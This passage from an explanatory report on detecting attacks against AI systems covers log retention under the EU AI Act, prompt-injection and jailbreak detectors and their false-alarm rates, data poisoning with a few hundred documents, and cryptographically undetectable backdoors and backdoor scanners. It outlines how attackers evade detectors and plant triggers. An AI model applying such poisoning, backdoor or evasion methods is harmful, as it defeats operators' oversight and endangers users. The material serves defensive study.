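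The cost of storing these records depends on what the model processes. A million short text conversations a day, at 10 kilobytes each, take up 10 gigabytes. But an agent may reread a long document at every step, so that a single task produces many megabytes, and video from a door camera takes far more. Logging can also interrupt the service. According to Murtuza, LM Studio's request logs can grow to files of more than 500 megabytes, and an oversized or damaged file can cause server errors.

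The compromises that researchers have proposed all lose some evidence, and which attacks they hide depends on the method:

- *Redaction* removes names, account numbers and other private details before storage. A hidden instruction in an email would often survive this. But the address to which the instruction sent the stolen invoice is itself personal data, and redaction might remove the best clue to the attacker.
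- *Hashing* replaces each prompt with a short code computed from its text. The same prompt always gives the same code, so an operator who learns of a malicious prompt can check whether anyone has submitted it. But changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody can read an unfamiliar attack from its hash. This makes hashing a poor fit for evasion, in which attackers constantly vary their inputs.
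- *Short retention* keeps everything, but only for a while. It works for attacks that come to light quickly.
- *Selective retention* keeps records for longer where an incident would be more likely or more serious.

Ezell and colleagues favour a combination of the last two. Developers would store complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation became necessary. They would keep logs for longer when, for example, an agent can spend a user's money or views web pages about weapons. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could get the complete ones on request. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero-retention contracts would prevent some investigations, and suggest limiting who can get one.

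This seems better than storing only hashes or redacted text, because investigators can't know in advance which details they will need. It doesn't help much with slow attacks, though, because an extension saves only the records that still exist when someone requests it, and an operator who knew which conversations to keep longer would already have solved much of the detection problem.

### What EU law will require

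The EU's AI Act takes some of these decisions away from operators, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Most spam filters and general chatbots fall outside this class. Three of its articles concern logs:

- *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to identify risky situations and trace how the system worked. Meeting this requirement is the job of the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.
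- *Article 19* requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as they are under its control.
- *Article 26* puts the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for logs under the deployer's control.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

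If it takes 90 days on average for anyone to suspect an attack, keeping logs for six months instead of 30 days raises the chance that they still exist at that point from 28% to about 86%. But a log can meet the time requirement and still lack the evidence. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding gaps in compliance, distinguishes five ways in which logging can fall short of the Act. It can miss required types of event, lack required fields, expire too soon, rely on sampling or manual entries, or fail to show which version of the system was running.

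On their reading, the required fields include the time, the output, the operator's identity and a *reference* to the input. A reference is enough if the input is a file that stays in place. If the input was a web page or an email that someone has since deleted, the log shows that the system read something but not what it read.

Driouich and colleagues tried the tool on questionnaires from nine AI systems. Expert reviewers had marked a logging problem in two of them. One system kept its logs for too short a time, and the other's logs lacked required structure. Most of the questionnaires had only three or four items, spread over several subjects, so the other seven systems may also have inadequate logs.

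### Does anyone read the logs?

The best-known evidence on this is old. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a study by a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, speaking in each to a developer of machine learning models and to the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said that they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, possibly because it counts the three organisations without a usable answer as lacking tools too.)

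The study also explains why security staff would have missed an attack. When a program starts on a company computer, the computer can log this and send the entry to a central system, where analysts look for anything unusual. The analysts received no comparable logs from models, and the researchers called machine learning systems "illegible" to them. One analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". The sample contained no start-ups, and ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity, so the typical company was probably even less prepared.

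Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that developers carry out the attacks they fear most on their own system and check that each one leaves a trace in the records that analysts receive. This is still good advice, because the test costs little compared with a real incident and would quickly reveal whether the logs omit prompts.

Three years later, for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. None reported monitoring models for attacks, and several did not monitor their models at all. Others tracked accuracy, compared current data with last month's, or waited for clients to complain. The researchers note that these checks might catch poisoning that damages a model's performance but could easily miss a subtle evasion.

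Some interviewees also misunderstood where an attack would come from. One, whose company let outsiders query its models, believed that only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could use adversarial examples. Somebody who believes this has little reason to check the queries. The exception was a data scientist in military intelligence, who said of attacks on models that "we see it all the time". Military systems presumably face more determined attackers, but the people who run them also expect attacks and are more likely to recognise one.

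Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people recruited through a freelancing website, who can't represent a whole industry. But their interviewees, mostly data specialists, described much the same situation as the people in the 2020 study, half of whom were there to represent security.

In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks on models and treated the choice of records an investigator should collect as an open question. MITRE's ATLAS now provides the catalogue, and there are detailed lists of records to collect and commercial tools for storing them. It is less clear whether anyone uses these tools to look for attacks. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations and finds that teams collect information on everything from data processing to customer segments and business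 results. This monitoring is mainly for checking whether the product works.

*It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how practitioners turn experimental models into working products, describes automated alerts that notify engineers of unusual behaviour. At one participant's organisation, the alert goes off when incoming data is missing. An alert for unusual behaviour might catch an attacker who floods a model with strange inputs, but it probably wouldn't catch a well-formed email with a hidden instruction. The study also found that poor communication between the people who develop models and the people who run them can make logs and alerts less useful. Mink and colleagues had found a similar gap between data scientists and security staff, and one interviewee had never worked on a project with the company's security team. In such a company, alerts may go to engineers who have never heard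 of attacks on models and never reach the security analysts who have.

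## Can a manipulated input be told from an ordinary one?

An operator who logs everything still can't have people read millions of entries a day, so a program called a detector has to pick out the suspicious ones. Detectors can catch many crude attacks, but they do much worse on inputs designed to look ordinary. When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms are false.

### What a detector measures

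A detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, and a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Judging a detector therefore requires both its detection rate, the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags.

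A detector can score an input using a second model trained on hostile and harmless examples, or using a statistical test of how unusual the input is. Some detectors instead blur an image slightly and check whether the main model changes its answer. These methods assume that an attack leaves a mark on the input. The misspelling in a phishing page that asks for a "Passwrd" is an obvious mark, but a mathematically optimised image may not have an obvious one.

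A computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by 1 in whichever direction lowers the total, which then falls by 3,072. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 55, the square root of 3,072. The attack shifts the total more than 50 times as far as noise does, but the change to each pixel is too small for a person to see. A test of the image's brightness, contrast or graininess would find nothing odd. Real networks are far more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in them in much the same way.

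Sometimes the only difference between an attack and normal use is the intention. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security experts, lawyers and officials, gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make it harder for face recognition to identify them. It is unclear whether this should count as an attack, and a camera can't distinguish this person from someone who wears sunglasses because the sun is bright.

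### A test of ten detectors

By 2017, researchers had largely failed to build image classifiers that gave correct answers on adversarial examples, and several groups had turned to detecting such examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated each one with an attack tailored to it. Five had added no protection, three had added a little, and two had helped only on simple images. Even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present, six of the ten were much less effective than their developers believed.

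Two of the detectors show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Both were trained on examples of attacks, and on images of handwritten digits they caught about 98% of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who was unaware of them. An attacker who took the detectors into account succeeded every time, with changes to the images that were only 10% to 13% larger. On small colour photographs, even against the unaware attacker, the detectors could catch 70% of the attacks only by also flagging 40% of the harmless images.

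These ten detectors are now of historical interest. But the study also showed that features researchers had thought were inherent to adversarial examples were by-products of the attacks they had tried.

### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting manipulated inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them than it seems. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a picture, not work out what the picture originally showed. The proof is a reduction, a method for turning a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

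A classifier assigns a label to every input. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input instead of labeling it. The proof requires a measure of distance between images, such as the largest change to any pixel. In an example from Tramèr's slides, a classifier labels a picture as a tabby cat with 90% confidence. With a little noise added, the picture is still a short distance from the original, but the classifier labels it as guacamole with 100% confidence.

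Call a classifier robust at distance ε on a picture x if it gives the correct label for x and for every picture within ε of x. Call a detector robust at distance ε on x if it labels x correctly and, for every other picture within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. (It has to label x itself because otherwise a detector that refused everything would count as perfect.)

The theorem is that anyone who has a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2 on at least as large a share of pictures. Given a picture x̂ that someone may have manipulated, the new classifier works as follows:

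1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, answer with that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector doesn't refuse, and answer with the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose that x is a photograph of a cat on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and that an attacker has moved it by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector gives x̂ a label, the label must be "cat", because x̂ is within ε of x and the detector never gives a wrong label there. If it refuses, the search is certain to find something, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector does label x. The search may come across a different picture x′ first, but that does no harm. A direct route is never longer than a detour, so

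d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

x′ is therefore also within ε of x, so the detector must label it "cat" too. This makes the new classifier correct, without guessing, on every picture where the detector was robust.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one or two digits flip on the way, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can work out the original message only if a single digit flipped. So a code that can detect two errors can correct one.

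He also proved the converse. A classifier robust at distance ε/2 gives a detector robust at distance ε, which refuses any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2 of it. This detector also refuses harmless pictures on which the classifier wasn't robust. The proof requires a distance measure under which any two pictures have a point halfway between them, as the usual measures do. Detection and classification are thus equally hard, except for the factor of two in distance and the time they take to compute.

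The theorem is useful for checking claims that sound plausible. One published detector was reported to be robust on 75% of a set of colour photographs at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, one could build a classifier that was robust on 75% of them at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. He thinks the claims were more likely wrong, mostly because researchers had tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks. One group had claimed to detect changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could swap one digit for another.

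However, the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector. The search in step 2 would take impossibly long for a neural network, so the theorem produces a classifier that nobody can run. Tramèr's argument for scepticism therefore also depends on the observation that classifiers seemed to be limited by training data rather than computing time. His construction uses no additional data, so it would be surprising if it greatly improved on the best classifiers. But this is evidence about the methods of 2021 rather than a proof, and somebody may yet find a way to use more computing time to make classifiers robust. Tramèr also leaves open whether an efficient version of the reduction exists, though he considers it implausible with his approach.

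The proof also covers only attacks whose size can be measured by a proper distance. Stickers and patches don't fit, because the usual measure of a patch's size breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Prompt injection isn't limited to small changes, since an attacker can add whole paragraphs to an email. The theorem is also about the worst input anybody could find, which the phishers who blurred logos were not looking for.

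### Ten attacks among ten million queries

Suppose that a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile queries and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day:

- it raises 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms;
- it raises 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000, false alarms.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking one day's alarms takes more than 800 hours, which is full-time work for over 100 people. Most of them would not see an attack in a normal week, and they would probably start dismissing alarms without looking closely.

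A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a perfect rate would add only 0.1 true alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million. If there were 10,000 hostile queries a day instead of 10, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Requiring two different detectors to agree would probably not reduce false alarms to the necessary rate of one in a million harmless queries. It would if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, but they probably make many of the same ones. For example, a technical manual full of commands looks like a prompt injection to almost any detector.

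The problem is much less serious if the operator only wants to stop attacks. It can block all 10,010 flagged queries automatically, and 99.9% of its harmless traffic will still get through. The attacks fail, but because nobody looks at them, the operator doesn't know there were any. This may be quite common, since blocking takes much less work than investigating. A company could therefore have a good defence against attacks and still have nothing to report.

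### How good are real detectors?

The detector in the example is better than most real ones. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues built a prompt-injection detector for low false-positive rates in *PromptShield* (2025). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.3% of the attacks in their test, while Meta's PromptGuard, a well-known earlier detector, caught 9.4%. With 10 attacks a day, the new detector would catch six or seven and PromptGuard about one, and each would still raise 10,000 false alarms.

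Jacob and colleagues also point out that the problem depends on who runs the detector. A company that provides a model to everyone has to screen ordinary chatbot conversations, which contain almost no prompt injections because people rarely attack themselves. The developer of a single application screens less harmless traffic, and that traffic is more uniform.

For jailbreaks, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares the false-positive rates of four detectors on the same harmless prompts. The rates were 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for GuardrailAgent itself and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. At 10 million harmless queries a day, these rates would produce between 10,000 and 220,000 false alarms daily.

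Many published false-positive rates come from test sets too small to show that a rate is very low. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% on a test set of 465 records. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, one can be 95% confident only that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 harmless inputs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes at least 3 million.

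The most informative recent comparison is *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026). Liu ran 15 detectors on text that an AI agent receives from its tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. Two of the three test sets came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate agents at work. For each task, Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls without any attack, so every result was certain to be harmless. He then planted instructions in the data, made the same calls again, and counted a result as hostile if it differed from the clean version. The third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions with instructions inserted.

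The table shows eight of the detectors. The false alarm figures use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any harmless result in it. For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
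|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
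| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

The best detectors are good, and much better than those of a few years ago. But a 1% false-positive rate is ten times the rate in the worked example, and Horizon-Labs's 0.0% is based on 339 harmless results, so its true rate could be almost 1%. False alarms also accumulate, because an agent may read many results in one task. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to the message "Password updated.", which would have stopped a task that was going normally.

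A detector's results on one test set are a poor guide to its results on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its public training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. The BIPIA attacks that Liu tested it on were not among them, but they came from the same source and were inserted into the same kinds of text. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks used in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught these 53 inside tool results no more often than the nine it wasn't trained on (52.1% against 55.8%). It had apparently learned to recognize typical test items rather than attacks in general.

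*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports the same problem with a different kind of detector, one that reads a language model's internal activity. Fomin, who works at a security company, combined 18 datasets, trained the detector on all but one, and tested it on the one he had left out. The detector scored a random hostile text higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time on familiar datasets, but 91.2% of the time on unfamiliar ones. An operator's own traffic would also be unfamiliar. One reason for the drop is that many datasets are entirely hostile or entirely harmless, so a detector can do well in training by learning which dataset a text comes from.

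Harmless text that resembles instructions is a common source of false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 5.7% on retrieved documents, mostly because of text that describes commands, such as technical documentation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) includes a test on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. The best detectors flagged none, but another detector, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three.

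Attacks are even harder to detect in long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026; the first author is a different Liu) tested nine detectors on research papers, résumés, program code and email threads, some with an inserted message written as if from someone in authority. Two detectors flagged every document, and two others flagged none. DataSentinel, which several of the same researchers helped develop, flagged every harmless research paper and 77% of harmless email threads. *PIShield* (2025) described its detector as having few false alarms and few misses, even on long texts. In the later test, that detector raised no false alarms but missed 34% of the attacks in research papers and 85% of those in emails.

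The two comparisons also differ on Prompt Guard 2, which flagged almost no harmless tool results in Liu's test but between 41% and 95% of harmless documents in *LongPIBench*. The length of the documents, or how the researchers fed them to the detector, may explain the difference. Either way, an operator has to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic rather than rely on a published one.

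None of these tests used real traffic, and Liu didn't include closed commercial detectors, some of which may be better. But the attacks were standard ones from public collections, and detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### Looking across many queries

An attack may be easier to recognise from a series of queries than from any one of them. Someone trying to get an image past a filter may submit dozens of nearly identical versions and watch how the answers change. An operator can look for this by comparing each new input with recent ones from the same account. Someone copying a model may send far more queries than other customers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting the number of queries and monitoring for anomalies to defend against attackers who can submit many queries and learn from the answers.

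Judging accounts instead of queries also helps with the base-rate problem. Suppose that the 10 million daily queries come from 100,000 accounts, of which 10 are hostile, and that a detector is as accurate for accounts as the one in the example was for queries. It would raise about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones a day, few enough for a small team to check. But a detector may not be this accurate for accounts, because many legitimate customers also send near-identical inputs, for example when they reword a prompt that didn't work, test their own software, or fill in the same template for every invoice.

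Attackers can also avoid the pattern. In the phishing contest described earlier, one team needed fewer than five queries on average to get a page past a detector. An attacker who builds a copy of the model can use it to test thousands of variations of an input, and the operator sees only the final version.

*Extraction* is hard to detect because the attacker, like a good customer, wants correct answers to a wide variety of realistic inputs. If the start-up that copies a translation service spreads 100,000 translations over 50 accounts and 30 days, each account sends about 67 ordinary sentences a day. Limits on volume would catch only a hurried or careless attacker, although AI companies have reported discovering some very large campaigns. Linking the accounts through payment details or timing may not prove extraction, because the accounts of a large company's employees would be linked in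 the same way.

*Membership inference* can be even less conspicuous, since a single query may be enough. A hospital model that assesses patient records is supposed to receive them, so the attacker's query looks ordinary. An attacker checking whether thousands of people were in the training data would have to send thousands of records, and that volume might reveal the attack, but one checking a single neighbour or employee would not stand out. The operator can make the attack less informative by withholding the confidence score, which helps the attacker estimate the model's error. This is probably more useful than trying to detect the attack.

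### Most attackers may not be this careful

This is arguably too pessimistic, because it judges detectors by the cleverest attackers. The phishers who misspelled "Password" weren't trying to defeat a statistical test, and neither are people who paste a well-known jailbreak into a chatbot. Horizon-Labs caught 82% of standard prompt injections in one of the two agent simulations and 100% in the other. Even two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated had caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the detectors.

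Detectors can also make attacks take more work. If a detector catches 82% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs between five and six on average to get one through. If the operator closes an account after each alarm, the attacker also needs four or five new accounts. That may be enough to put off a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but it would hardly deter someone trying to steal a company's invoices. Attempts aren't independent in practice, because an attacker who has found a wording that works can use it again.

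This reply seems right about prevention, and operators should use detectors. It is less reassuring about whether operators know what attacks they face. If a detector catches mainly crude attacks, its operator sees mainly crude attacks and, as with the phishing detector, can find out whether there are better ones only by searching the inputs that raised no alarm. In the example with 10 hostile queries a day, a detector that catches 65% of them misses three or four. An analyst who read 10,000 of that day's unflagged queries would have about a 1 in 300 chance of seeing one of those.

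## Can a poisoned or altered model be told from a sound one?

An operator could examine the model itself before deploying it, instead of screening every input for a trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests are almost useless for this. Purpose-built scanners find most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in small models, but attackers who know how a scanner works can evade it. In theory, a dishonest supplier can build a backdoor that no practical test would reveal.

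### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the model should give the right one regardless. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers "Lima" to a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito. If the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model answers "Quito".

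Suppose a buyer tests this model on 1,000 questions. Khilar's models answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without a backdoor, so the buyer would count about 880 correct answers either way. A larger test would hardly help. If the phrase appeared in one ordinary question in ten million, a test of 100,000 questions would have a 1% chance of including it, and the score would then change by one question.

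The buyer can't find the trigger by guessing either. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary has 49,152 of them. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

Standard benchmarks can also fail to reveal a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They ran the original and backdoored models on eight well-known tests of language and reasoning. The backdoored model scored slightly higher on four and slightly lower on three, and no score changed by more than one percentage point.

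### How little poison it takes

In that study's main experiment, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

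Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict, so it is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

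The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Its success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack on Llama.

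These results don't show that 250 web pages are enough to plant a useful backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a model could learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours, such as writing subtly insecure code, need more examples. Their pre-training backdoors also didn't survive the later fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They cite earlier work in which backdoors did survive such training in larger models, but those backdoors weren't planted during pre-training. A model with 13 billion weights is also small compared with leading models.

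The study undermines the practice of judging the risk by the share of training data an attacker controls. Earlier researchers had assumed a share of about 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much as the attack needed. A developer who vetted only the sources that supply at least 0.1% of the data could miss the poison entirely.

Spot checks would probably also miss the poisoned documents. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set has about 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about 3 million for a 95% chance.

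An automatic filter is more likely to work, and false alarms matter much less than they do for detectors that screen a model's inputs. A developer can throw away 0.1% of the harmless documents without anyone having to investigate them. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which were too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expected this could plant 625, so that 250 would remain. Gibberish is also unusually easy to filter out, whereas documents that teach a model to agree with a user's mistake can be written in good English.

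### Backdoors that nobody can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can build a backdoor that the bank cannot detect.

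Write h for the model that honest training would give, with the answers +1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject". The dishonest company produces a different model h̃ together with a secret key. Anybody with the key can take any application x and quickly find a very similar one, x′, for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes tests such as trying every possible input. The proof's requirements depend on what the bank can see.

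*If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers*, the company can use a digital signature to backdoor any classifier. A digital signature is a code attached to a message. Anyone can check that the code fits the message, but only someone with a secret key can produce one that does. In outline, the company adds a component to the finished model that treats the least important digits of an application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. To find even one application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. Even if it obtained some backdoored applications, it couldn't make a new one.

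*If the bank has the weights*, it might notice the component that checks signatures, so the company needs a different method. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one for two simple kinds of network. Honest training picks most of these networks' weights at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only how to combine their results. The dishonest company runs the same program on the same data but draws the random weights from a rigged source with a hidden pattern. For one kind of network, recognising the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows a fast way to solve such problems, and some modern encryption depends on this. The proof for the other kind uses a similar assumption about finding hidden structure in random data. If these assumptions hold, the bank can inspect all the weights, the training data and even the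 random numbers, and still do no better than guess whether the the model was rigged.

Most commercial networks have many layers and adjust all their weights during training, so the proof for a bank that has the weights doesn't cover them. According to Khilar, later researchers have proved related results for larger image networks and for a class of deep networks, in one case even against a bank with unlimited computing power. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to two simple designs, but none of these proofs covers commercial chatbots.

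The more important limit is that the attacker in these proofs constructs the weights, so the proofs apply to a dishonest supplier but not to someone who plants poisoned web pages. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because any trigger a model can learn from examples is simple enough for someone with the weights to reconstruct. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspected that backdoors made by poisoning would not meet their definition.

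The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. A little extra training on the bank's own data may not help, because the company can make the signature backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each application can work if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. If the company designed the backdoor to use larger changes, the noise needed to disable it might make the model useless.

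### How well scanners work

The largest blind tests of backdoor scanners come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. NIST ran the contestants' scanners on models the contestants had never seen, some of them backdoored. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

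Most of the successful scanners used trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the model change its answer on many different inputs. Others looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which is faster because it doesn't require running the model. But this method worked best on small models for which the scanner had known clean and backdoored models to compare with.

The report gives the results mainly as AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner has an AUC of 1. The best trigger inversion scanner in each round reached between 0.86 and 0.96 on models for ordinary image and text tasks. On models that look for malicious network traffic, the best result was 0.71. In the language model round of April 2024, four teams reached 1.00.

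One of these perfect scores belonged to BAIT, a scanner that looks for a backdoor's output rather than its trigger. The backdoors in that round made a model produce a fixed sentence. A model with such a backdoor tends to finish the sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. In a wider test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. Three of the 125 were OpenAI models that the team could fine-tune and query but not inspect, so the method doesn't need the weights.

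Perfect scores in a contest partly reflect which backdoors were chosen. NIST had admitted only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took the best scanner from each of the four teams with perfect scores and tried it on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. Still, a backdoor that works only half the time may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

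Scanners also tended to do well only on the kind of model they were built for. Some that performed well on one round of image models did poorly on the next, when NIST changed the models and triggers. Despite a perfect score in testing, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models, because a trigger no longer has to be a fixed phrase. It can be a topic, a style or the course of a conversation.

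False alarms were a persistent problem, and some came from real weaknesses that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, if all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the model may learn to label any picture with enough grass as a cow. Grass then works like a trigger. If a scanner reports it, the weakness is worth fixing even though nobody attacked the model.

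Even when a scanner recovers a planted trigger, people may not recognise it. In a related contest on image models, tools produced pictures of the triggers they had found, and 100 people tried to pick the right description of each from eight options. With one of the better tools, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised wood grain and 3% an apple, both below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

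### New methods for language models

Several methods published or evaluated in 2026 are meant to recover the trigger from a language model when the tester doesn't know what it is or whether there is one.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned training examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the internal process that determines which earlier words influence the next one.

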